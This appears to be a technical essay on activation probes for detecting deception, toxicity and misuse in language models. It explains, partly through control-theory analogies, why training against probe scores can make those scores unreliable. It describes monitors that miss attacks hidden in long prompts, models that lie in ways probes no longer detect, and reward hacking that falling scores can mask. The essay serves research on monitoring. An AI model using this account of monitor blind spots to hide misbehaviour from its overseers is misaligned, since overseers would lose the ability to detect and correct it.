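# Why measuring a model's internals becomes unreliable once those measurements steer its training

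## Activation probes and the training loops that use them

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a language model's output, such as deception, from the numbers the model computes while producing that output. Developers first built probes to monitor models. More recently, researchers have begun to train models on probe scores to make responses with bad scores rarer, so the scores help shape the model they measure. Control engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, which is how to learn about a system from data recorded while a controller uses those same data to steer it.

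### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes that read the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They chose that layer by cross-validation. The model computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. The probes performed as well as mid-sized language models on the same monitoring task, with about a millionth of the computation.

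Fitting a probe takes labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, let a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, answer toxic internet comments and had a separate text classifier mark each answer as toxic or harmless. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and fitted a probe to 500 of the resulting vectors. The formula of a linear probe is

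score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w a vector of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The product w·x means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting then adjusts w and b in small steps to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose two honest and two lying responses have the activations below.

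| Response | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Fitted probe: x₁ − x₂ − 1 | Difference of means: 2x₁ − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0, 0) | −1 | −4 |
| B, honest | (2, 2) | −1 | 0 |
| C, lying | (2, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| D, lying | (4, 2) | +1 | +4 |

The fitted probe has w = (1, −1) and b = −1, and it separates the classes perfectly. A new response with activation (3, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to an 82% probability of lying.

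The last column shows the main alternative, the difference-of-means direction, which needs no fitting. It is the average activation of the lying responses, (3, 1), minus that of the honest ones, (1, 1), which gives (2, 0). It does worse here because it gives B and C the same score. Lying adds 2 to the first coordinate, while some unrelated feature (say, how formal the text is) moves both coordinates together. The fitted probe cancels the effect of formality by subtracting x₂, which the difference-of-means direction ignores.

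In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a case like this to argue that a fitted classifier can tilt away from the direction along which the network represents the concept. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other kinds, and interventions along their directions had more effect on the model's output. The directions found by a fitted classifier and by difference-of-means can be very different. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied models that receive conflicting instructions from the system and the user. Both methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosine similarity between their directions was 0.069, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 parallel. Good classification therefore doesn't establish which direction represents the concept. This matters little when a probe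 is used only to raise alarms, but it matters much more once training pushes activations along the probe's direction, w.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the table, the fitted probe reaches 1.0. The difference of means scores the bad example higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the fourth, which gives 0.875.

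AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it would not change if every score fell by the same amount, although a fixed alarm threshold would then miss more cases. It can also make a probe look better than it is. The favoured probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test data, at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

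### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model's weights determine the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides fine-tuning into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each, the trainer computes a loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

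Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 and one given 90% has a loss of 0.11. Lowering the loss makes the example texts more probable.

Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The method that matters most here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Its loss for one pair is

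−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model (usually a copy of the starting model), and σ is the sigmoid. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

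In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, known as rollouts, and a reward function gives each a number. A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples several rollouts for one prompt and computes for each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the first two of four attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the reward would contribute nothing to the update.

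Without a constraint, this process can move a model far from where it started. Trainers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on. The same reasoning applies to a probe fitted on the starting model.

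The penalty gives only partial protection. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large training runs omit it, and that keeping a model close to its starting point limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not fix the reward. The penalty also does not directly constrain the activations that probes read. It compares probabilities over text, and two networks can assign nearly the same probabilities to the same text while computing them through different activations.

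### Where a probe's score enters

Probe scores are attractive for training partly because they are cheaper than other graders. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate that their probes cost about a ninetieth as much as the grader that supplied their labels, a large model with web search. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers a second reason, that training on outputs rewards responses that merely look right, while a signal from inside the network might be harder to satisfy superficially. Critics respond that developers should never train on internal signals. Developers who do can put the score in four places.

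A trainer can use a probe as a loss term by adding λ times its score to the ordinary loss. The gradient then runs back through the probe into the activations. Wehner and Fritz did this while fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments. The share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 35% with the probe term and to 38% without it.

A probe's score can serve as a **reward**, making up all or part of the number that reinforcement learning maximises. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B this way. They ran probes on a frozen copy of the starting model and rewarded the model being trained when the probes' scores indicated that it had properly retracted or corrected a false claim. Their full pipeline cut hallucinations by 58%, of which 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.

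A probe can label preference data for DPO by ranking candidate answers. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz sampled five answers per prompt and marked the one with the lowest toxicity score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected. Training on these pairs reduced toxic answers from 23% to 14%. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so small differences between their figures are weak evidence.

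A probe can be used to filter rollouts, determining which responses may influence the update. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) gave zero reward and zero advantage to rollouts that a probe flagged for padding, meaning reasoning written after the answer was settled. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a simpler version that drops flagged rollouts from training.

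The four programming attempts show how a filter differs from a penalty. Suppose a probe flags the first attempt for cheating on the tests. If the trainer subtracts 1 from its reward, the rewards become 0, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages become −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, so the update now discourages the flagged attempt instead of encouraging it. Under Parekh and Goyal's filter, the rewards are the same but the flagged attempt's own advantage is zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. In both cases the arithmetic would be identical if the first attempt were an honest solution flagged by mistake, so the probe's errors affect the update in the same way as its correct readings.

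### Watching and steering

Many probes are not used in training. Google runs probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that scores every token as the model processes it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. An alarm from such a probe may stop a response, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

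Engineers call this arrangement an open loop because the measurement has no effect on the system. Probes can also fail in an open loop. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did poorly on long ones, even though the probes' outputs had not caused the prompts to become longer.

Training on a probe's score creates a feedback loop. The model writes a rollout, producing activations as it does. The probe turns those activations into a score, the score affects the weight update, and the updated model writes the next rollout. From the second round on, the probe's earlier scores have partly shaped the activations it receives. The preference experiment of Wehner and Fritz is a milder case, because the starting model wrote all the candidate answers and the probe labelled them once. Prasad and colleagues took activations from a frozen copy of the network. This keeps the measured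 network constant, but the text it processes still comes from a model that the scores have changed.

Home heating shows the same contrast. If a timer controls the boiler, a thermometer in the house only measures the temperature. Wiring it to the boiler makes it a thermostat, so its position now affects the heating. If it hangs above a radiator, its reading will settle at the target while the rest of the house stays cold. The thermometer still measures the air around it accurately, but that air has become less representative of the house.

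So a score that falls during training needs interpreting. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this a central question, because training against an internal representation can change the representation as well as the behaviour. In the two-number example, lying response D had the activation (4, 2) and scored +1 before training. After training, the same prompt yields a response that scores −1. The model may now answer honestly, with the activation (2, 2). It may tell the same lie with the activation (4, 4), in which case someone would have to fit a new probe to detect it. Or it may tell a different lie, whose activation was always near (3, 3) and which the probe would have missed even before training. The score drops by two points in each case, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

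## What makes a probe a valid measure of misalignment

Whether a falling probe score is good news depends on which of at least three things the probe measures. It may measure a behaviour in one response, such as a lie. It may measure a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do across many situations. Or it may measure whether a concept is present in the activations, regardless of what the model does with it.

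### Behaviour, disposition and concept

To refuse a request for poison instructions for the right reason, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, so a probe for harm may score high on a good refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction and refusal along another. Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their judgement that the instructions were harmless. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed, so a probe on that signal would have given almost the same scores even though the models' behaviour had become much worse.

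Training against a probe that detects when a model recognises harm could make the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because one way to lower the probe's score is to weaken the recognition that refusals depend on. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. When a model correctly refuses a harmful request, it relies on recognising harm to decide what to do, but its answer does not express harm.

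Where a probe reads the activations also matters. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write a harm score as a weighted sum of a judgement about the request, the model's plan to refuse, and an error. If the plan dominates, the score is a poor check on the model, since any framing that stops the model from refusing also lowers the score. They tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 models. Just before the reply began, the activations revealed 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, but this gain tracked the model's refusal decision. At the end of the user's request, the signal was largely independent of that decision but fragile. On reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' detector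 in every model tested.

Researchers disagree about whether deception probes detect the intent to deceive. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested existing probes on false statements that the model made without this intent, such as when it answered sarcastically, played a medieval peasant, or translated someone else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they detect falsehood or its surface features. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studied probes fitted on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and found that the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that such probes do capture the intent to deceive.

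The variance figures show that the instruction matters more than the facts the model lies about, but a probe that detects obedience to an instruction to say false things would produce the same pattern. Such a probe would also react to sarcasm and recitation. If every false statement in the fitting data is also a deception, we can't use those data to distinguish a falsehood probe from an intent probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined eight earlier probes and found that developers often call a probe a deception probe when they have in effect trained a lie detector.

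Better probes detect a wider range of lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) combined a very diverse set of falsehoods with probes that read many layers and token positions together. These probes worked well on models lying about a hidden goal, where an earlier attempt had failed. But someone still has to decide what should count as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) narrows the target by defining falsification, concealment and equivocation separately.

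A disposition is harder to detect from a single response. Fel and colleagues, for example, measure sycophancy by letting a model answer a factual question, having the user object, and recording how often the model changes its answer. One changed answer is weak evidence, because the disposition is a matter of how often the model gives way. A disposition can also arise from training data in which hardly any examples display it. In Fel and colleagues' preference data, a language-model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. Training on these data still made the model more sycophantic, and removing the examples that a sycophancy probe scored highest reduced the effect only slightly.

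### The score and its error

The word "error" has no meaning until someone has fixed the target. Let m be the true quantity for one response, for instance 1 if it gives harmful help and 0 if it doesn't. Let s be the probe's score on the same scale. Then

s = m + e

where e is the error. This equation assumes nothing. It defines e as whatever separates the score from the truth, and e may well depend on m.

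A probe that detects harmful requests might give 0.9 both to a refusal and to full instructions for making a poison. As a measure of harmful help, its error is +0.9 on the refusal and −0.1 on the instructions. As a measure of whether the request was harmful, its error is −0.1 on both. The probe and the activations are the same in each case, so the errors differ only because m, the quantity the probe is meant to measure, differs.

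The error consists of **reproducible error**, which recurs for the same kind of response, and fresh noise, which is the rest. Suppose a model recites a villain's lines three times, and a deception probe gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Nobody is deceived, so m is 0. Averaging the three errors gives an estimated reproducible error of +0.8 for recitals, which leaves noise of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Averaging over a hundred recitals would shrink the typical noise to a tenth of its size for a single recital, but the reproducible error would remain.

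The line between noise and reproducible error depends on how finely one describes the responses. A fixed probe on a fixed model gives the same text the same score, so the noise comes mostly from differences between the texts the model samples. If the recitals that scored 0.9 were all in verse, then part of what looked like noise is a reproducible error for verse. The distinction matters because training can make a kind of response more common but can't make a chance result recur.

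### Three kinds of validity

A probe may be valid in one sense and fail in another:

- **Ranking:** bad responses score above good ones. AUROC measures this.
- **Calibration:** the expected m at a given score equals the score. Of the responses that score 0.8, 80% should be bad.
- **Validity for change:** when the model changes and its average score falls, average m has fallen too.

Suppose a model gives 50 honest answers and 50 outright lies. After training, it gives 50 honest answers and 50 that mislead by leaving something out, which count as just as bad as the lies. The average of m is therefore 0.5 in both cases. Three hypothetical probes score these responses as follows.

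| Probe | Honest | Outright lie | Omission | AUROC before training | Average score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.925 → 0.925 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Partial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 → 0 |

The inflated probe ranks responses perfectly, but none of the responses it scores at 0.90 are lies. The constant probe is perfectly calibrated because it scores every response at 0.50 and half of them are bad, but it can't distinguish the bad responses from the good ones. It never falsely indicates an improvement, but only because its score never changes.

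The partial probe ranks the starting model's responses perfectly and is perfectly calibrated on them. After training, its average score has fallen from 0.5 to 0, although the model misleads people just as often. The probe's error on every omission is −1, and no test on the starting model's responses could have revealed this because they contained no omissions. The expected m at a score of 0 has risen from 0 before training to 0.5 after it.

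For averages, the equation gives

change in s = change in m + change in e

so a fall in the score implies a fall in misalignment only if the average error has fallen by less than the score did. Neither ranking nor calibration on old data guarantees this.

Conversely, a probe can rank responses badly and still be a valid measure of change. For example, a score with no reproducible error but normally distributed fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5 has an AUROC of only about 0.56. Over 10,000 responses, however, the standard error of the average score is 0.05. If the share of lies falls from 50% to 20%, the average score falls by about 0.3, more than four times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Fresh noise therefore has little effect on a comparison of averages, as long as it still averages zero after training.

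Noise worsens a probe's calibration even if it averages zero. The highest-scoring responses are disproportionately those on which the noise happened to be positive, so their true m tends to be lower than their score.

### Failures that need no feedback

These distinctions show up in probes that nobody has trained a model against. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted compliance probes in each of 20 domains and tested them on the others. The probes ranked examples almost as well in other domains (AUROC 0.943) as in their own (0.952), but their calibration worsened, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies growing from 0.023 to 0.156. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in its own domain gave a median of 7% elsewhere, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile.

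*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar shift in monitors for AI agents. A threshold set for 10% false alarms on one sample of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75 (18.67%) in the next sample. This would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand trials. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, reports changes in ranking separately from changes in the share of attacks caught at the chosen threshold.

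Recalibrating a probe can correct a misplaced threshold but not a poor ranking of harmful and harmless examples. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes for harmful requests that reached an AUROC of 0.996–0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless text. On closely matched harmful and harmless requests, the same probes reached only 0.701–0.860. Choosing a new threshold from the matched examples still left substantial errors.

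Kramár and colleagues fitted probes for Gemini on short prompts, set the alarm thresholds on validation data, and then hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts full of software code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% and 87.88%, respectively.

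Averaging can do this. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each. The attack alone averages +5, the code alone averages −1, and the two together average −0.9993. The error is reproducible because it depends on the length of the prompt. In this idealised case, a long prompt containing the attack still scores higher than one without it, but ordinary differences between codebases would hide a gap of 0.0007.

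Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks to 1.34% but took 22 times the training resources. A new design, which scores sliding windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3.03% without training on any long prompts. Taking maxima can also make a probe flag too many harmless prompts. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

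All these failures occurred because the inputs changed while the model stayed the same. A different problem arises when a developer uses a probe as a reward. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, 2026) trained a language model to write exercises for a second model, the solver. In mathematics and coding, an exercise counted as useful if the solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver during training takes a lot of compute, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the exercise writer to predict usefulness. Usefulness is desirable, unlike misalignment, but the probe has the same role as a misalignment probe in a reward.

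Wolf and colleagues warn that a probe may classify held-out examples well but give nearly the same reward to everything the current model writes. Held-out accuracy and calibration don't reveal this, so the researchers also measured the variance of the reward over 512 exercises sampled before training. Of the four probes they compared this way, a mathematics probe had both the lowest calibration error (0.041) and the lowest variance (0.008). A coding probe for the same solver had a calibration error of 0.093 and a variance of 0.145. Training on the coding probe roughly doubled the share of useful exercises, from 10.1% to 20.0%, while training on the mathematics probe raised it by a factor of 1.7.

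This comparison has weaknesses. None of the probes was a strong classifier (balanced accuracy was 0.59 to 0.66, against 0.5 for guessing), so an excellent probe with flat scores remains a possibility that the comparison did not test. The reward also included a fixed penalty for invalid exercises, which were far more common in coding, and this may account for some of the extra variance there. Across all twelve probes, variance before training correlated with the rise in reward during a short run (r = 0.735), but the correlation was 0.95 within mathematics and −0.20 within coding, with only six probes in each. Wolf and colleagues therefore use the variance only as a rough check for flat scores.

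A probe score that barely varies is worse than an uninformative one if the training recipe rescales it. Under GRPO, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. If a difference of 0.01 is smaller than the probe's reproducible error, the update may follow that error as strongly as it would follow a real difference. High variance doesn't prove that a probe is valid, because a probe that reacts strongly to an irrelevant feature also has high variance.

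### Five levels of monitoring

After training on a probe, a developer may want to know whether the model "remains monitorable". The answer depends on how much of the monitor the developer may replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

1. The original probe still works, unchanged, on the trained model.
2. A new linear probe works, fitted on the trained model's activations at the same layer.
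3. A new nonlinear probe works at that layer.
4. A probe works at some other layer of the trained model.
5. A separate model can detect the property from the input or the output.

Passing the fifth level doesn't show that a probe can read anything from the trained model's internals, because a text classifier that catches lies would pass even if no probe could find them.

Whether a model counts as monitorable after training can depend on the level. In one run, Fel and colleagues trained a model with a probe for opening a forbidden file and let gradients flow through the probe's score. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, while a refitted linear probe reached at least 0.97. The model was therefore almost perfectly monitorable at the second level, which allows refitting, but no longer monitorable at the first, which uses the original probe. Anyone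 who reports that a model "remains monitorable" has to name the level.

A probe's score alone doesn't show which kind of validity it has. Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't test calibration, and what the score shows also depends on the test examples. For the forbidden-file result, Fel and colleagues ran the trained model over responses that the starting model had written. This shows that the trained model's activations still distinguish the starting model's cheating from its honest work. It can't show whether either probe would catch cheating that only the trained model does, like the omissions that the partial probe scored at zero.

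## How feedback correlates a probe's errors with what it measures

Suppose a probe's score is s = m + e, where m is the true quantity and e is the probe's error, and that m and e start out unrelated, so the probe errs in the same way on good and bad responses. Training on the score can still link them, because it responds to their sum and so affects both. Control engineers know a simpler version of this problem, in which a few lines of algebra give the size of the resulting mistake.

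### A loop that hides the system inside it

Suppose the temperature in a house, y, depends on the heat from the boiler, u, and on the weather, e:

y = θu + e

All three are deviations from their averages, and θ is the number of degrees that one extra unit of heat adds. An engineer wants to estimate θ from records of u and y, while a thermostat sets the heat by the rule

u = r − ky

Here k is how strongly the thermostat reacts, and r is a reference signal from outside the loop that is unrelated to the weather, such as random changes to the dial setting.

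The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest squared errors in y. With enough records, its slope approaches E[uy]/E[u²], where E is an average. This ratio would equal θ if the heat were unrelated to the weather. But cold weather lowers y and the thermostat then raises u, so u and e tend to move in opposite directions.

Substituting each equation into the other gives

u = (r − ke)/(1 + θk)

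y = (θr + e)/(1 + θk)

Let σr² and σe² be the variances of r and e. Since r and e are independent, their product averages to zero. The factor (1 + θk)² appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves

least-squares slope → (θσr² − kσe²)/(σr² + k²σe²)

With θ = 2 and k = 1, the slope is 1.7 when the variance of r is nine times that of the weather, 0.5 when the two variances are equal, and −1 when r doesn't vary at all. In the last case, every record lies on the line y = −u/k, which is the thermostat's rule solved for y. In the records, more heat then goes with a colder house, which correctly describes the thermostat but not the boiler, which the engineer wanted to know about.

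Four records are enough to see the middle case:

| Dial, r | Weather, e | Heat, u | Temperature, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The products uy add up to 4 and the squares u² add up to 8, so the slope is 0.5. A million more records in the same proportions would give the same slope, because the error comes from bias, not from a shortage of data.

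The formula is a weighted average of θ and −1/k, with weights σr² and k²σe². *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same structure for electricity grids. For example, the voltage at a factory determines the current it draws, but the current also affects the voltage through the rest of the grid. The measured relation between them is an average of the factory's behaviour, weighted by the size of disturbances outside the factory, and the grid's behaviour, weighted by the size of disturbances inside it. Data from a large fault elsewhere on the grid therefore describe the factory well, while data from everyday fluctuations may not.

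*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a company that wanted better control of the level of molten metal in a casting machine, which it regulated with a valve. The company fitted models to records of normal operation, but a controller designed from those models performed very poorly. The records came from a closed loop with large disturbances and little outside variation, and the fitted model was strongly biased towards the negative inverse of the controller in that loop. In a later experiment, the engineers added a test signal to the valve's command at a few frequencies. They used only the data at those frequencies and obtained a model close to the theoretical one.

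### Using the reference signal to recover θ

In the thermostat example, an engineer who records r can avoid the bias by computing

E[ry]/E[ru]

instead of the least-squares slope. Since the dial is independent of the weather, e drops out of both averages. The numerator is θσr²/(1 + θk) and the denominator σr²/(1 + θk), so the ratio is exactly θ. In the four records, the products ry add up to 24 and the products ru to 12, which gives 2.

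Statisticians call r an instrumental variable, which must influence the input and be unrelated to the error. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives the counterpart for systems with memory, which takes the same ratio separately at each frequency. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) proves error bounds for an estimator of this kind that works with an unknown and possibly nonlinear controller, provided the controller reacts only to past outputs.

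The cost is precision. With N independent records, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

(1 + θk)σe/(σr√N)

For θ = 2, k = 1, equal variances and 900 records, the standard error is 0.1, three times what it would be without feedback. If the dial's movements were a tenth as large, it would be 1.0, and the estimate of 2 would be nearly worthless. Al-Tawaha and colleagues likewise find that a controller can keep a system stable and still leave the instrument weak. In *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) show that accuracy is poor at exactly the frequencies where the feedback controls the system well. They also point out that an estimate formed as a ratio can have infinite variance in a finite sample, because noise may bring the denominator close to zero.

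### When feedback does no harm

Feedback alone doesn't make least squares fail. In the example above the weather affects the boiler instantly. Suppose instead that the thermostat reacts one step late:

uₜ = rₜ − kyₜ₋₁

If the weather at each step is unrelated to earlier weather, then the current heat is unrelated to the current weather, because the heat depends only on past weather. Least squares then converges to the correct θ, even if nobody adjusts the dial.

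Real disturbances tend to persist, however. Let θ = 2 and k = 0.25, leave the dial alone, and let half of each shock w carry over to the next step:

eₜ = wₜ + 0.5wₜ₋₁

The temperature then equals wₜ. The thermostat responds to the previous reading with heat of −0.25wₜ₋₁, which changes the temperature by −0.5wₜ₋₁ and cancels the part of the shock that carried over. Each temperature is now unrelated to the previous one, and so to the current heat. Least squares therefore gives a slope of 0, as though the boiler had no effect, even though the thermostat is using it to cancel the whole carried-over shock.

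An engineer who knows how the weather persists can still find θ from these records. Half of the last shock should have carried over into the temperature, but it was absent. Heat of −0.25wₜ₋₁ must have cancelled it, so θ must be 2. Prediction-error methods use this principle by fitting a model of the system together with a model of the noise and choosing the pair that best predicts each output one step ahead. If the engineer also has to estimate the carry-over, these records aren't enough, because θ = 1 with a carry-over of a quarter predicts them equally well. Moving the dial would distinguish the two explanations.

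In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) traced long-standing confusion over this point to the failure of certain common methods. Correlation and spectral analysis, applied directly, return the inverse of the feedback when the loop has no other source of variation. The survey also shows that prediction-error methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that feedback doesn't necessarily make them less accurate.

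Enqvist states two conditions for a correct result: the data must be informative, for example because the reference signal varies enough, and the model must be able to describe both the true system and the true noise. If the noise model is wrong, the squared bias at a given frequency is the product of three factors:

- the variance of the shocks divided by the power of the input,
- the share of the input's power that the noise causes through the feedback,
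- the squared error of the noise model.

In the late thermostat example, these factors are 16, 1 and 0.25. Their product is 4, so the bias has size 2, the difference between the true θ and the estimate of 0. Making any one factor small enough removes most of the bias. In Enqvist's simulation with 10,000 samples, a model with the right structure for the system but an oversimplified noise model was visibly biased, while one with the right structure for both the system and the noise was accurate.

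Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, worked out how to set up the noise model so that the bias disappears. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, object that the disturbances in real systems are often too complex to model accurately. They prefer an indirect method, which estimates the whole loop from the reference signal and then uses knowledge of the controller to work out the system inside it. For linear systems, this method is consistent even if the noise model is wrong, but Goodwin and colleagues note that it is sensitive to errors in the assumed controller, such as those that arise when a valve reaches its limit. Dahdah and Forbes (2024), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, say that ignoring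 the loop may give acceptable results when the bias is small.

A probe's equivalent of a noise model would describe how the probe's errors are distributed and how they change as the language model changes. Held-out accuracy on the starting model's responses doesn't provide that description.

### A simple model of training on a probe

None of these theorems applies directly to training a language model. Training isn't a linear controller, and a trainer sees the score but seldom the true misalignment, whereas an engineer records both u and y. The model below is an original illustration, not a published result. It takes from control theory only the idea that a feedback loop reacts to a signal and its error together.

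Give every possible response a fixed misalignment m and a fixed probe error e. Over the starting model's responses, let m and e be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances σm² and σe². The task pays c for each unit of misalignment, as a programming task does when a solution that cheats passes more tests. The trainer subtracts λ times the probe's score, so the reward is cm − λs. Training then multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

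exp(η(cm − λs))

where η measures how hard the trainer optimises.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that exponential reweighting is the unique optimum for a trainer who maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same result. Here η is 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient. If two responses are equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1 and 0, their probabilities become 73% and 27% at η = 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning and approximates it with 8,192 responses per prompt, sampled from the starting model.

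Since s = m + e, the exponent can be rewritten as

η(c − λ)m − ηλe

The factor therefore splits into one part that depends only on m and another that depends only on e. Multiplying a normal density with variance σ² by exp(tx) moves its mean by tσ² and leaves its shape alone. So training produces these shifts:

change in average m = ηcσm² − ηλσm²

change in average e = −ηλσe²

When c = 1, λ = 0.8, and η and both variances are 1, average misalignment rises by 0.2, the average error falls by 0.8, and the average score falls by 0.6. A developer who watches only the score sees improvement while the model becomes more misaligned.

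Now suppose the developer saves checkpoints as η grows from 0 to 1 and has an independent way to measure m at each. The averages lie on a straight line along which the score falls by 3 for every unit that misalignment rises. Among the responses of any single checkpoint, the slope of s on m is still +1. The probe and its formula are the same throughout, and the slope of −3 comes from the training. Other penalties give other slopes:

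| Penalty, λ | Change in m | Change in e | Change in s | Slope of s on m across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1 |
| 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.33 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | +4 |

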